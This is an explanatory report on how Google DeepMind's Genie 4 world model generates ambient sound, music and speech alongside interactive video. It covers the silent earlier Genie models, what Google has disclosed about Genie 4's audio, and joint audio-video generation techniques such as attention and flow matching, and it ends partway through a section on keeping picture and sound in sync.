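# Native audio generation in Google DeepMind's Genie 4 world model

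## What is a world model, and why were Google's earlier ones silent?

Genie 4 is an AI system that simultaneously generates a scene for a user to explore and the sound of that scene. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced it on 27 October 2026 in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it is Google's first real-time world model with its own audio. Genie 1, 2 and 3 produced only silent video.

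In this report, a world model is a model that generates the next moments of an explorable scene in response to what the user does. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with Genie's two leads, Jack Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term. His colleague Shlomi Fruchter explains that a world model predicts what happens next in a scene, given someone's actions in it, much as a language model predicts the next word of a text.

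### Video generators, game engines and world models

A video generator such as Google's Veo takes a description and returns a finished clip. Nobody can intervene while the clip plays, so the generator can work on all of it at once. Genie can't do this, because it doesn't yet have the user's next move. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview from Google's 2026 developer conference, Parker-Holder called Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model".

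A game engine also responds to buttons, but it does so by keeping a list of what exists (this door, oak, closed, at these coordinates) and a set of rules for what can happen to it. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) describes the cycle that all computer games share: update the stored state according to the player's input, then draw that state on the screen. People write the rules for both steps by hand. The paper's own system, GameNGen, is a neural network that ran the shooter DOOM without those rules, producing new pictures in response to the player's actions. However, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains, GameNGen's training examples came from an automated player's sessions in DOOM, so the network learned to continue pictures that the original game's rules had produced.

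Genie does not copy a single game. The model simulates everything "with no game engine running in the background", as Fruchter puts it. If the user bumps into a ball, the ball rolls because the model has learned from video how such scenes continue, not because a programmer wrote a rule for balls. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of AI, called this "game engine 2.0" in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. He predicted that learned weights would one day absorb all the complexity of Unreal Engine, a widely used commercial engine.

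A conventional game engine tracks the state of objects and plays recorded sounds when those states change. When an oak door closes, for example, it plays a recording of a slam, louder or softer depending on where the player stands. A world model has no engine, so it has no explicit entry for the door and no code that registers the slam. It has only a series of pictures in which a brown shape moves. Nothing in them triggers a recording, so the sound has to come from a model as well.

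### One step of the loop

In Project Genie, the web app that runs Genie, users press W, A, S and D to move, the spacebar to jump and the arrow keys to turn the camera, according to Google's help page, *Get started with Project Genie*. Suppose a user stands in a generated corridor and presses W. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that computes the next frame from the past frames and the key press. In the corridor's next frame, the far door is slightly larger and the walls have moved outwards. The screen shows this frame, and the network then uses it, together with the earlier frames and the user's next key press, to compute the one after. At Genie 3's speed of 24 frames per second, the network must produce a new frame about every 42 milliseconds.

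This kind of generation, in which each output becomes part of the next input, is called *autoregressive*. Language models write the same way. After a model continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat", it uses the whole phrase, including "mat", to predict the next word. The weakness is that mistakes also become part of the next input. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) gave this as the reason why generating a world step by step is generally harder than generating a whole video. The result is *drift*, the gradual loss of consistency as a simulation runs. For example, Project Genie's help page lists as a known issue that streams sometimes get darker over time. Google doesn't say why, but a plausible mechanism is that one frame comes out slightly too dark, and the next frame then continues the darker scene.

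The loop is also *causal*, meaning each moment depends only on what came before it. For example, if a glass falls off a table, a generator that works on a whole clip can begin the wobble in second two because the smash in second three already exists in rough form. A causal generator has to produce second two before second three exists, and in an interactive world the smash might not happen because the user could still catch the glass.

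Doing all this with raw pixels would be far too slow. AI Engineer's *Building Image and Video Generators from Latents to Control* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the Google DeepMind researcher Sander Dieleman, puts a raw 30-second high-definition clip at several gigabytes. Developers therefore first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the picture into a small code, called the *latent*, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. In the talk's example, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32, which reduces 65,536 positions to 1,024, each holding several numbers about its patch of the image. For video, the latent is often about a hundred times smaller than the original. The world model makes its predictions on these grids, and the decoder turns the results into images.

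Genie 2 filled in the grid for each new frame using *diffusion*. In training, the network receives images with random noise added and learns to estimate the clean originals. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise. Many different images could lie behind that noise, so its first estimate is a blurry average of them. The procedure moves a small step towards that estimate, then estimates again from the slightly cleaner result, and repeats. Broad shapes form before fine detail, so a rabbit's silhouette appears before its whiskers. Dieleman's talk presents Genie as a hybrid of the two methods, generating frames in temporal order and using diffusion within each frame.

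The repetition is slow because a diffusion model may need some fifty passes through the network for one output. Developers reduce the number by *distillation*, training the network to cover many small steps in one jump. Parker-Holder and colleagues had a distilled version of Genie 2 that people could play in real time, but its pictures were worse, and the samples they published came from the slower, undistilled model.

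### Sound as numbers

A digital recording is a list of measurements. A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a *sample*, and the number of samples per second is the *sampling rate*, commonly 48,000 for video. A recording can hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. At 48,000 samples per second, that is 24,000 cycles per second, which is above the human hearing limit of about 20,000.

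Audio involves very little data compared with the pictures. At 24 frames per second, each frame comes with 2,000 audio samples, or 4,000 in stereo, while a single frame at Genie 3's resolution contains about 2.8 million colour values. The amount of data therefore can't be what kept the earlier models silent. Audio does have stricter timing, however. A screen can hold one picture for 42 milliseconds without bothering the viewer, but a loudspeaker needs a new sample about every fiftieth of a millisecond, and the listener may hear a click if there is a gap of even a few milliseconds.

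Most current generators of images, sound and video work on compressed codes, called latents, instead of pixels or waveforms, according to *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025). An audio encoder might, to use invented figures, replace each stretch of 2,000 samples with 64 numbers. A decoder then rebuilds a waveform that sounds much the same, even where individual samples differ.

### From Genie 1 to Project Genie

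The project grew out of work on training general AI agents in simulated environments. In a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Parker-Holder recalls that in 2022 his team didn't have environments that were varied enough, so they decided to train a model that would generate them. Internet video was the obvious raw material, but it shows only what happened on the screen, not which button the player pressed.

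Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found a way round this in *Genie*. One part of their system compared successive frames and summarised the change between them as one of eight codes. Each code kept the same meaning from scene to scene, so a player could learn them like the unlabelled buttons of a new controller. The model had 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and learned from 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games, at only 160 by 90 pixels and 10 frames per second. Genie 1 took only picture frames as input, so it made no use of any soundtracks the videos had.

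Genie 2 followed in December 2024 and moved to three dimensions, with keyboard and mouse control. Its worlds could last up to a minute, though most published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds, and Parker-Holder later said the worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. Its resolution was 360p, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. In August 2025 Genie 3 doubled that to 720p, ran in real time at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for a few minutes. It could reproduce a place that was out of view for as long as a minute, and users could change the weather or add a character by typing an instruction.

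Public access to the Project Genie app began on 29 January 2026, when Google opened it to adult subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in the United States, with a limit of 60 seconds per world (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026). The announcements of Genie 2, Genie 3 and Project Genie don't mention sound. The list of limitations for Genie 3 includes illegible text and imperfect geography, but not the lack of sound.

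### What a silent world leaves out

In *Ask a Techspert*, Fruchter says that the "observation" a world model predicts is visual for now, although in principle it could include touch or smell. That definition leaves out the information in sound. *EchoWM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a world model that does generate sound, describes it as feedback from which users learn about physical contact (through footsteps and collisions), the surrounding space (through ambient noise) and the people in it (through speech). *Cosmos 3* (2026), which presents NVIDIA's world models for robots and other machines, goes further and treats sound as evidence about events, since many events are defined as much by how they sound as by how they look.

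Materials are the plainest case. A floor of stone and a floor of painted plywood can look identical, and one footstep settles the question.

Adding sound changes how the model has to handle events out of view. Genie 3 could bring back the same trees when the user turned round, but in a silent world, whatever lies behind the camera only has to be right when it comes into view. With sound, a river behind the user has to stay audible, and a car approaching from the left has to exist before anyone sees it.

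Some uses of world models also require speech. Describing how schools might use them, Parker-Holder imagines a teacher who leads a class through ancient Rome and stops to ask a passer-by what is going on. Genie 3, the model behind the app he was presenting, could draw the passer-by but not generate a spoken answer.

### Native and added audio

A world model can generate sound together with the pictures (*native audio*), or a second model can add it afterwards, using the finished pictures as input (*added audio*). Zhang and colleagues note that researchers traditionally added sound to video afterwards, but that newer systems increasingly generate both at once.

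*Audible World Models* (2026) adds sound to a finished 3D world. The system identifies the objects that should make noise, gives each one a fixed position and an echo-free sound, and calculates how that sound would reach a listener. For single sources, the direction of the sound was off by about 7 degrees on average, measured against the geometry of the constructed world. But the method works offline and needs explicit geometry, which Genie 3 does not build. In a live world, a second model would also have to wait for each new frame before adding sound, and that sound would not affect what the frames show.

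### Likely reasons for the silence

Google's announcements of the earlier models and its researchers' interviews with heise online and a16z speedrun give no reason for the silence, but the technical record points to some likely ones.

Google already had the basic know-how. Zhang and colleagues count Veo 3 among the models that generate pictures and sound jointly, and Google had Veo 3 before it announced Genie 3. But Veo delivers finished clips. Google probably hadn't yet solved how to generate both live, with a new frame due every 42 milliseconds and no access to what comes next. Parker-Holder told heise online that running Genie 3 in real time, with long memory and high resolution, was "technically very demanding" even without sound. Each key press has to be sent to a cluster of Google's chips, which generates a picture and sends it back.

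A lack of suitable training data may be a second reason. A world model with sound needs footage with natural audio, clear actions and known camera movement, and Zhang and colleagues found that these rarely occur together. The scenes they rendered in Unreal Engine had exact camera positions but no natural sound. General internet video had plenty of sound but no record of anyone's actions. Gameplay recordings had plenty of speech, but some of it was the players' own commentary, and a model trained on them without care might well generate voices that don't belong to anyone in the scene.

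The lack of sound may be due to the team's priorities as much as to technical difficulty, at least in Genie 1 and 2. The team wanted environments for training agents, and first had to get controls, memory and speed to work. It tested SIMA, a DeepMind agent, in Genie 2 and Genie 3 on tasks that don't require hearing, such as opening a red door.

Other developers' world models were mostly silent too. Zhang and colleagues compared the reported abilities of seven interactive world models, including Genie 3, and found sound in only one, Happy Oyster, which had ambient noise and music but no speech. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), which describes another of the seven, lists native audio as future work. This suggests an obstacle across the field more than an oversight at Google. At the 2026 developer conference, heise online still listed ambient sound, moving people and 4K resolution among the things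 Genie could not produce. Parker-Holder replied that the team had "pretty good ideas for the next few steps".

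## What sound does Genie 4 generate, and what has Google disclosed?

Genie 4 generates ambient sound, music and speech while the user explores, and the sound changes with the scene. Most of the public evidence is Google's own recordings and the prompts used to make them, and Google has published far less about the technology.

### Release and access

Google launched Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a research preview for "trusted testers", a small group of outsiders it had selected. Gangwar reported that access would expand within weeks to AI Ultra subscribers, through the Project Genie app, and to early partners on the Gemini API, which lets other developers' software use Google's models.

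That wider access had begun on 18 November, when *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that "eligible" AI Ultra subscribers could use the model. Subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan could only join a waitlist, according to passages of Google's announcement reproduced in らぼまる's Japanese news item *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026). The same update added a gallery of users' worlds and an assistant that helps people design worlds through chat, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

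Developers got access next. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026), dated 19 November, describes interactive worlds at 720p with native audio and real-time controls. Genie 3 already ran at 720p, so the API version of Genie 4 adds sound but not higher resolution.

Google's 18 November announcement uses the phrase "for the first time" about real-time native audio, which Gangwar limited to Google's own models. The same claim about the whole field would probably be false, because Happy Oyster already had sound in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where Google's entry was still Genie 3. The comparison doesn't show which developer first added speech.

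### Ambient sound and the sound of events

Gangwar reported that, according to Google, Genie 4 adds ambient sound even if users don't describe it. Someone who types only "a beach at dusk" should therefore hear waves.

On the Genie 4 model page, Hadsell and colleagues give two other examples, cheering crowds and leaves that crunch underfoot. The crunch is harder to time than the sound of waves, because it has to coincide with a footstep that the user triggers by pressing a key. Waves can sound right at almost any moment.

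The model page contains 18 different prompts for demonstrations, and five of them specify sounds:

- **A dragon race.** The user rides a black dragon at 140 km/h through a mountain course and should hear wingbeats, high wind, crackling embers and a distant volcano.
- **A room full of porcelain animals.** The user walks through it holding a wand. The requested sounds are tiny: creaking floorboards, quiet breathing, fingers shifting on the wood, and porcelain clinking faintly.
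- **A river with two axolotls.** The camera is under water, and the prompt describes bubbling, gentle currents and a muffled resonance.
- **An illustrated city street.** The drawing style must stay the same throughout, but the prompt combines it with natural traffic noise, tyres and footsteps.
- **A saxophonist on a floating platform.** Besides the saxophone, the prompt includes wind and the soft movement of a lake.

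These sounds are more varied than background noise. The dragon prompt doesn't describe a volcano in the landscape, so the rumble has no visible source and the model can't derive it from the picture alone. In the porcelain room, several sounds come from the user's simulated body. In the river, the model has to get the acoustics of the place right as well as the sounds of the objects in it, since water changes how everything sounds.

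The other 13 prompts are better evidence for Google's claim that Genie 4 generates sound without being asked. Two of them appear in the page's audio section, although neither mentions sound. One describes a packed railway platform in 1980s Japan with a long red train at the edge, and the other describes a young couple riding a motorcycle across a bridge outside Hong Kong at dawn. If an engine is audible in the motorcycle recording, the model added it without a request in the opening prompt.

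The word "opening" is needed because users can also type instructions while a world is running, which this report calls *steering*. Hadsell and colleagues say that these live prompts can shape sound as well as events and camera angles. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a post in which Google also advertised steering a world's "soundscape". A user might start with a quiet street and then type that a brass band comes round the corner. The model page doesn't list any live prompts for the station or the motorcycle, so we can't rule out that someone requested their sounds while the worlds were running.

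A prompt also shows only what Google asked for. The motorcycle prompt specifies a driver without a helmet, but Popular AI cites viewers who saw a helmet appear on a rider partway through the clip. If the model can depart from an instruction about something so visible, the list of sounds in the porcelain prompt doesn't establish that the recording contains all of them or that they come at the right moments.

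### Music

Popular AI lists music among the sounds that Genie 4 generates, along with environmental noise and dialogue. Google's short descriptions give music less prominence. The 18 November announcement describes a range "from ambient soundscapes to character dialogue", and the model page's audio section mentions leaves, crowds and speech.

The clearest published example is a world that Google started from a reference image, in which a middle-aged man in a loose brown suit plays the saxophone on a concrete platform in the middle of a misty lake. His fingers should move naturally as he plays. The user can move the camera anywhere over the water, which makes the scene harder to generate than a video of a performance because the music has to continue while the player is out of view. In a real place, it would also get fainter as the listener moved away.

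The prompt also rules out background music "beyond the instruments physically present in the scene". Google is asking for music that has a source in the scene, without a score that only the audience would hear. The most likely reason is that the model sometimes adds an unwanted score. Much online video has music laid over it, and a model trained on such video could easily learn to add music too. Google doesn't give this explanation, and the prompt's author may simply have been cautious.

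None of the 18 prompts includes a request for a musical score, so they don't show how well Genie 4 can produce one or whether the music would follow the action, as a game's soundtrack does when a fight begins. The saxophone prompt doesn't specify a tune, key or tempo, so it doesn't test whether a user can control the music in any detail.

### Dialogue

Google's claims about speech are the most ambitious. Gangwar says that users can make characters talk to each other or react to what happens around them, and that the dialogue adapts as the scene changes. Hadsell and colleagues add that characters "can speak directly with you".

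Reacting to the user and reacting to events in the world are separate abilities. If a user walks up to the inspector on the Japanese platform and asks when the train leaves, an answer would be a reaction to the user. If the user then types that it starts to rain, and the inspector complains about the weather, that would be a reaction to an event. In the second case, nobody has to address the inspector, but the speech has to fit something that did not exist when the scene began.

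The published prompts offer little help in judging either. None of the 18 includes dialogue, specifies a language or accent, or calls for anyone to talk. Several include people who might plausibly speak: the inspector, a magician with a peacock in a box, and an audience member after a show at the Royal Opera House. The prompts therefore don't show whether a user can dictate a character's exact words, how the model selects a voice, or whether it can keep two voices distinct in a crowd.

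They also leave the user's half of the conversation unclear. A note on the model page says that the people in the recordings used a keyboard, a mouse and text prompts, so in these demonstrations the character speaks and the user types. The phrase "speak directly with you" suggests that both sides talk aloud, but the page doesn't mention a microphone. It is also unclear whether Genie 4 writes the character's words itself or receives them from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the language model that monitors the scene and plans its next steps.

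The same note describes all the recordings as real-time interactions but adds "Sequences shortened". Cuts to scenery mainly hide dull or faulty stretches, but cuts to dialogue can also hide the pause between a question and its answer. Google may not have made any such cut, but the recordings can't show how quickly characters respond.

### One minute, two minutes or three?

Press reports at the launch gave Genie 4 a limit of two minutes and called this double Genie 3's, but they disagreed on what the limit measured. Gangwar described it as how long Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent. *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of a report in The Verge, described it as the maximum length of an experience, which had increased from one minute to roughly two.

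The first version is hard to reconcile with Google's statements about Genie 3. In August 2025 Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced that Genie 3 stayed consistent "for a few minutes". The abstract of their keynote on the model at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, likewise refers to "minutes of continuous interaction". If that is right, two minutes of consistency would not be an improvement, so it could not be a doubling.

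Three different quantities are being confused. *Session length* is how long the product lets a world run. *Consistency* is how long the world holds together before errors accumulate. *Visual memory* is how long something can stay out of view and still look the same when the user returns to it. For example, a user might pass a red kiosk at the start, turn back 40 seconds later and find it unchanged, and then have the session end at 60 seconds. The visual memory was at least 40 seconds and the session length was 60 seconds, but the session ended too early to show how long the world would have stayed consistent.

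| | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 60 seconds at its public release; 3 minutes since November 2026 | About 1 or 2 minutes, depending on the source |
| Consistency | "A few minutes" | Up to 2 minutes, in one press report |
| Visual memory | Up to 1 minute | No figure found |

"Double" makes sense for session length. Project Genie stopped every Genie 3 world after 60 seconds, although the model could apparently continue for longer. The limit may have been set because of cost, since every running world uses some of Google's chips. Google raised the limit to three minutes in the November update, according to overfeed.news. Google upgraded Genie 3 in other ways at the same time, so changes to the model may also have contributed to the longer sessions.

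Even the length of a Genie 4 session is uncertain. On the model page, under "Limited interaction duration", Hadsell and colleagues put it at "around a minute", half of what the press reported. The page mentions that subscribers and API users now have access, so Google has revised it since the launch, but may not have updated the session length. Alternatively, the limit may differ between the app, the API and the testers' version.

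On either figure, a subscriber in December 2026 could spend longer in a Genie 3 world than in a Genie 4 world with sound. The two-minute limit also restricts conversation to about 300 spoken words at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, and fewer if the characters wait while the user types.

Google's figures for consistency and memory describe what the user sees. There seem to be no equivalent figures for sound, such as how long a character keeps the same voice or whether a fountain sounds the same on a second visit.

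### Technical details that are missing

AI companies often publish a *model card*, a short document on how they built, trained and tested a model. Searches up to early December 2026 found no model card, technical report or API documentation for Genie 4. The API documentation very likely exists, since developers would need it to use the model. It may well answer some of the questions below, so "not found" is more accurate than "undisclosed".

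The details Google has not disclosed include the sampling rate, the number of audio channels, and the *latency*, the delay between a user's action and its visible or audible effect. With only one channel, a listener can't tell whether a car is approaching from the left or the right. Google describes the audio as "real-time", but that may mean only that the model produces each second of sound in no more than a second. A system could do that and still run half a second behind the user's key presses. Subscribers and developers now have access, so they could measure all this themselves.

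No scores from audio tests turned up either. The model page lists "audio accuracy" as a limitation and an area of ongoing research, without examples. The term could refer to the wrong sound, the right sound at the wrong time, or unintelligible speech, and users would notice some of these much more than others. Google is more specific about visual limitations, warning, for instance, that details shift more after several complex edits and that legible text often appears only if the user's description of the world included it. Google also reports internal safety evaluations before the preview, but the page gives no results.

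Google's disclosures about two other models show what a card for Genie 4 might contain. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that generates finished videos with sound. It was trained on audio, video, images and text. The audio and video had captions of varying detail, and Google removed near-duplicates and filtered the videos for quality and safety. Google DeepMind (2026) gives similar information about Lyria 3, its music generator, which uses diffusion on compressed audio codes and learned from captioned audio. These descriptions are brief and don't identify the recordings, but they describe the type of network and training data, which is more than Google's public pages on Genie 4 do.

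The Omni card is weak evidence about Genie 4's audio, even though Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni. Hadsell and colleagues credit Omni with anchoring the simulation's "appearance and behavior" but don't mention sound in that connection. Omni Flash also produces finished clips, not live worlds. The saxophone is no evidence of a link to Lyria either, since ordinary training video with sound would also include saxophones.

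The word "native" could describe either a single network that predicts both pictures and sound or two networks, one for pictures and one for sound, that exchange information at every step.

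## How can one model generate pictures and sound together?

Google has not published Genie 4's architecture, so this section explains methods that other developers have described in detail for their own systems. The two basic designs are added audio and joint generation, in which a model generates pictures and sound at the same time and each influences the other. Hadsell and colleagues announced "native audio", which suggests joint generation but does not specify which form.

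### The connection to Gemini Omni

Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, Google's family of models for creating and editing video, and this is the best available clue to how it generates pictures and sound together. Google's May 2026 model card for Omni Flash lists text, images, audio and video files as inputs and video with audio as the output. Google calls the model a transformer with "native multimodal support for text, vision, video and audio inputs".

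A transformer works on a sequence of *tokens*, lists of numbers that each stand for a small piece of text, picture or sound, and it updates each token using information from the others. This makes it fairly easy to feed different media into one model. But Google's sentence is about inputs, and a model could take in sound directly while a separate network generates it. Google also describes Omni as a combination of Gemini with its "generative media models", which might mean one network or several.

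Google disclosed slightly more about an older model. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes a video generator that applies diffusion to both "temporal audio latents" and "spatio-temporal video latents". In other words, the codes for sound are arranged only by time, while the codes for pictures are also arranged across the width and height of the image. Google did not explain how the sound and pictures affected each other.

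It is also unclear what "builds on" means. Genie 4 might have started from Omni's weights, or it might have been trained on videos that Omni generated. Starting from an existing model's weights is common, and both joint generators discussed below were built this way. If Google did this, it would still have had to turn a generator of finished clips into one that responds to key presses, and it may have changed the sound components along the way.

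The most specific link Hadsell and colleagues describe comes from a robotics experiment in which another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. The experiment shows that text can guide a running world from outside, but not where the sound comes from.

### Added audio: a second model for the sound

In film, *foley* means footsteps, rustles and other sound effects that someone performs to fit the picture. *SpecMaskFoley* (Zhong, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025), from Sony, automates this job. It builds on SpecMaskGIT, an existing model that generates sounds from a text description. That model may produce a convincing bark from the word "dog", but it can't time the bark to match when the dog on the screen opens its mouth. *SpecMaskFoley* adds a branch that lets the video control the timing.

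For a ten-second clip, the system works as follows:

1. Two existing networks analyse the video. Synchformer, which specialises in the timing of sound and picture, produces 240 sets of numbers that follow the movement. CLIP, which relates images to words, produces 80 sets that describe the content. The system averages the CLIP results into one description of the whole clip, because Zhong and colleagues expected them to carry more information about what is in the scene than about when things happen.
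2. The system represents the sound as a *spectrogram*, a grid that records how much energy there is at each pitch and moment. It divides this into 53 time steps and five pitch bands, which makes 265 tokens.
3. An aligner reduces the video information to the same 53 time steps and copies each one to all five bands. The low thud and the high click of a footstep therefore receive the same visual cue. Without this step, the team could not train the model.
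4. The model fills in the empty grid in 12 rounds, working on many tokens in parallel, and further networks turn the result into a waveform.

This approach takes little computing power to train. The SpecMaskFoley team left the original sound model unchanged and trained only the new parts, which have about 126 million parameters, on a single graphics processor with about 500 hours of video with sound. According to an automatic estimate, the video branch reduced the average timing error from about 1.2 seconds to 0.65. People take roughly two steps a second, so an error of 0.65 seconds could still put the sound of one footstep on the next. MMAudio, a competing model trained from scratch for this task, had an error of 0.48 seconds. SpecMaskFoley was faster, though, taking 0.47 seconds to generate ten seconds of sound on an H100, a data-centre processor, compared with 1.23 seconds for MMAudio.

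That speed makes live use possible. *Passing* (Takahashi, Nagashima and colleagues, 2026) describes an installation that the team built with the artist Ryu Furusawa and showed in Tokyo in April 2026. The screen shows the view from a monorail window, which Furusawa has rearranged so that parts of the landscape freeze, stretch or run backwards. A camera detects whether anyone is in front of the screen, and this influences which clip comes next. SpecMaskFoley generates the stereo sound live, at 32,000 samples per second, on a workstation with one RTX 4080, a consumer graphics card.

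*Passing* shows that a second model can keep up with moving pictures on modest hardware, but its task was much easier than Genie 4's. The team had rendered all the clips in advance and stored small versions of them, at 25 frames per second, for the sound model to use. A visitor could change the order of the clips, but the sound model never had to wait for a picture to be generated.

Takahashi and colleagues also left out CLIP and instead guided the content of the sound with recordings of the atmosphere inside the monorail, so the pictures mainly controlled the timing. Genie users can type any scene, and no developer could have a suitable recording ready for each one. The installation didn't need speech either, and the team removed human voices from the training data to reduce the risk of voice-like output. Since the rearranged journey has no correct soundtrack, the team and the artist judged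 the result by listening.

The main weakness of added audio is that information flows in only one direction. Suppose a dog barks behind the user and a pedestrian ahead turns to look. If the pictures come first, the world model has to show the pedestrian turning before there is any bark, and the sound model then has to infer that a dog was the cause. Speech is harder still, because the world model must draw lip movements before the words exist as sound. Giving both models the same script would help with the words, but the timing of every syllable would still have to match.

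However, a developer can add a separate sound model to an existing silent model without retraining the silent one, and can replace the sound model when a better one appears. Google could in principle have given Genie 3 sound this way.

### Joint generation: two ways to exchange information

A joint generator starts with noise for both the pictures and the sound, so neither has to be finished before the other begins. In a clip of a hammer driving a nail into a plank, the picture latents at first contain only a vague up-and-down movement and the sound latents only a vague rhythm. At each step, the network uses both rough versions to refine both. If the rhythm suggests an impact after 1.5 seconds, the network can bring the hammer down at that point. If the swing then turns out slower, the network can make the next bang slightly later.

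The exchange happens through *attention*, which a transformer uses to pass information between tokens. The network computes three lists of numbers from each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, then updates the token with an average of their values, weighted toward the best matches. When the query comes from a sound token and the keys come from picture tokens, the pictures influence the sound. Swapping these roles lets the sound influence the pictures.

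NVIDIA uses *shared attention*, in which picture and sound tokens form a single sequence. The technical report *Cosmos 3* describes a model with two "towers". One handles text and reasoning. The other generates pictures, sound and machine movements, all with the same weights, and a learned label marks each token's type. Every token in this second tower can draw on the text and on every other token the tower is generating, but the text tokens don't change in response to the pictures or sound.

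In Cosmos 3, adding sound to 720p video at 24 frames per second makes this sequence less than half a percent longer. The audio encoder turns one second of stereo sound into 25 tokens. The video encoder combines four frames into one step and reduces each 32-by-32-pixel area to one token, so a second of video comes to roughly 5,400 tokens.

The other approach is *cross-attention*, which connects two separate networks. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a technical report from the developer Kandinsky Lab, describes separate video and audio streams, each with its own weights. Both have the same number of processing blocks, 60 in the larger version. Within each block, a stream's tokens first exchange information with each other, then take in information from the text, and then from the other stream. Of the larger version's 29 billion parameters, 19 billion are in the video stream, 5 billion in the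 audio stream and 5 billion in the connections between them.

Separate streams let a developer reuse an existing silent model. Kandinsky Lab could keep its silent video model as the video stream, train a new audio stream separately, and then connect the two. This might well appeal to a company with a working silent world model. Shared attention needs no special connections, but the same weights have to handle both pictures and sound. The two systems differ too much in size and training data for their results to show which approach is better.

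### What the network learns to predict

Both systems use *flow matching*, which is closely related to the diffusion method Genie 2 used. The network again trains on real clips with added noise, but it learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the clean latents. Subtracting the right amount of that difference leads back to the clean clip.

For one picture track and one sound track, the noisy mixtures are

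$$\tilde p = (1-\sigma_p)\,p + \sigma_p\,\epsilon_p \qquad\qquad \tilde s = (1-\sigma_s)\,s + \sigma_s\,\epsilon_s$$

and the joint training objective is to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many clips:

$$L = w_p\,\lVert \hat v_p(\tilde p,\tilde s,c) - (\epsilon_p - p)\rVert^2 \;+\; w_s\,\lVert \hat v_s(\tilde p,\tilde s,c) - (\epsilon_s - s)\rVert^2$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

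- $p$ and $s$ are the clean picture and sound latents.
- $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_s$ are random noise of the same size as those latents.
- $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_s$ are the noise levels, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise).
- $\tilde p$ and $\tilde s$ are the noisy mixtures that the network receives.
- $c$ is the condition, such as a text prompt. In a world model it would also include the user's actions.
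- $\hat v_p$ and $\hat v_s$ are the network's two estimates. The network also receives the noise levels, which the formula leaves out for brevity.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the squared error, which grows quickly as an estimate gets worse.
- $w_p$ and $w_s$ are weights that set how much errors in the pictures and in the sound count.
- $L$ is the total error, or *loss*.

For example, suppose a clean sound latent is the single number 2, the noise is −1 and the noise level is 0.75. The network receives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the correct output is the noise minus the clean latent, −1 − 2 = −3. If the network estimates −2.6, its squared error is 0.16. Subtracting 0.75 times its estimate from the noisy value gives 1.7, compared with the true value of 2.

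Half of the formula measures errors in the pictures, and the other half measures errors in the sound. It has no term for synchrony, but it still rewards good timing because both estimates depend on both noisy inputs. If the noisy picture already shows when a hammer lands, the network can use that to predict the bang more accurately. Over many clips, training strengthens the connections that carry this information.

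The two noise levels can also differ. Cosmos 3 and Kandinsky 6.0 draw them independently during training, so the network sometimes gets a fairly clear picture with very noisy sound, and sometimes the reverse. When the picture is completely clean and the sound is pure noise, the task is to add audio to a finished video, so a joint generator can learn to do that too. Kandinsky Lab gives this as a reason for using independent levels.

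In practice, developers adjust the basic objective. During fine-tuning, Kandinsky Lab gave the video error a weight of 0.85 and the audio error 0.15, then added a separate penalty, with a weight of 1, for errors around the face to improve lip movements. In a later stage, the lab rewarded synchrony directly. The model generated several versions of each clip, automatic judges scored them on eight criteria, including timing and lip movements, and training favoured the better versions. In a comparison on prompts with speech, human judges preferred the new model's synchronisation in 41% of cases and the old model's in 17%, with no preference in the rest.

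Joint training can also do damage, so Kandinsky Lab took steps to stop the video's training signal from disrupting what the audio stream had learned. It weakened that signal in some blocks of the connections through which the video stream receives audio information, and cut it off entirely in the first. The settings that worked for another model, LTX-2, didn't work for its model, so the lab had to find its own.

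### Keeping pictures and sound on the same clock

Video frames and sound latents rarely come at the same rate, which makes them harder to align. At 24 frames and 48,000 audio samples per second, one frame spans 2,000 samples, or 41.7 milliseconds. An audio encoder like Cosmos 3's, which produces 25 latents per second, uses 1,920 samples for each latent, or 40 milliseconds. At these rates, a two-minute session, the longer of the two lengths given for Genie 4, would contain 2,880 frames and 3,000 sound latents. These rates are illustrative and are not Genie 4's own.

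If a developer pairs each frame with the sound latent of the same number, the sound is only 40 milliseconds early after one second, which few users would notice. But if a door closes in frame 1,440, at one minute, its slam is in sound latent 1,440, which plays at 57.6 seconds. The user hears the slam 2.4 seconds before the door closes. At the end of the two minutes, 120 sound latents have no matching frame, so 4.8 seconds of sound are lost.

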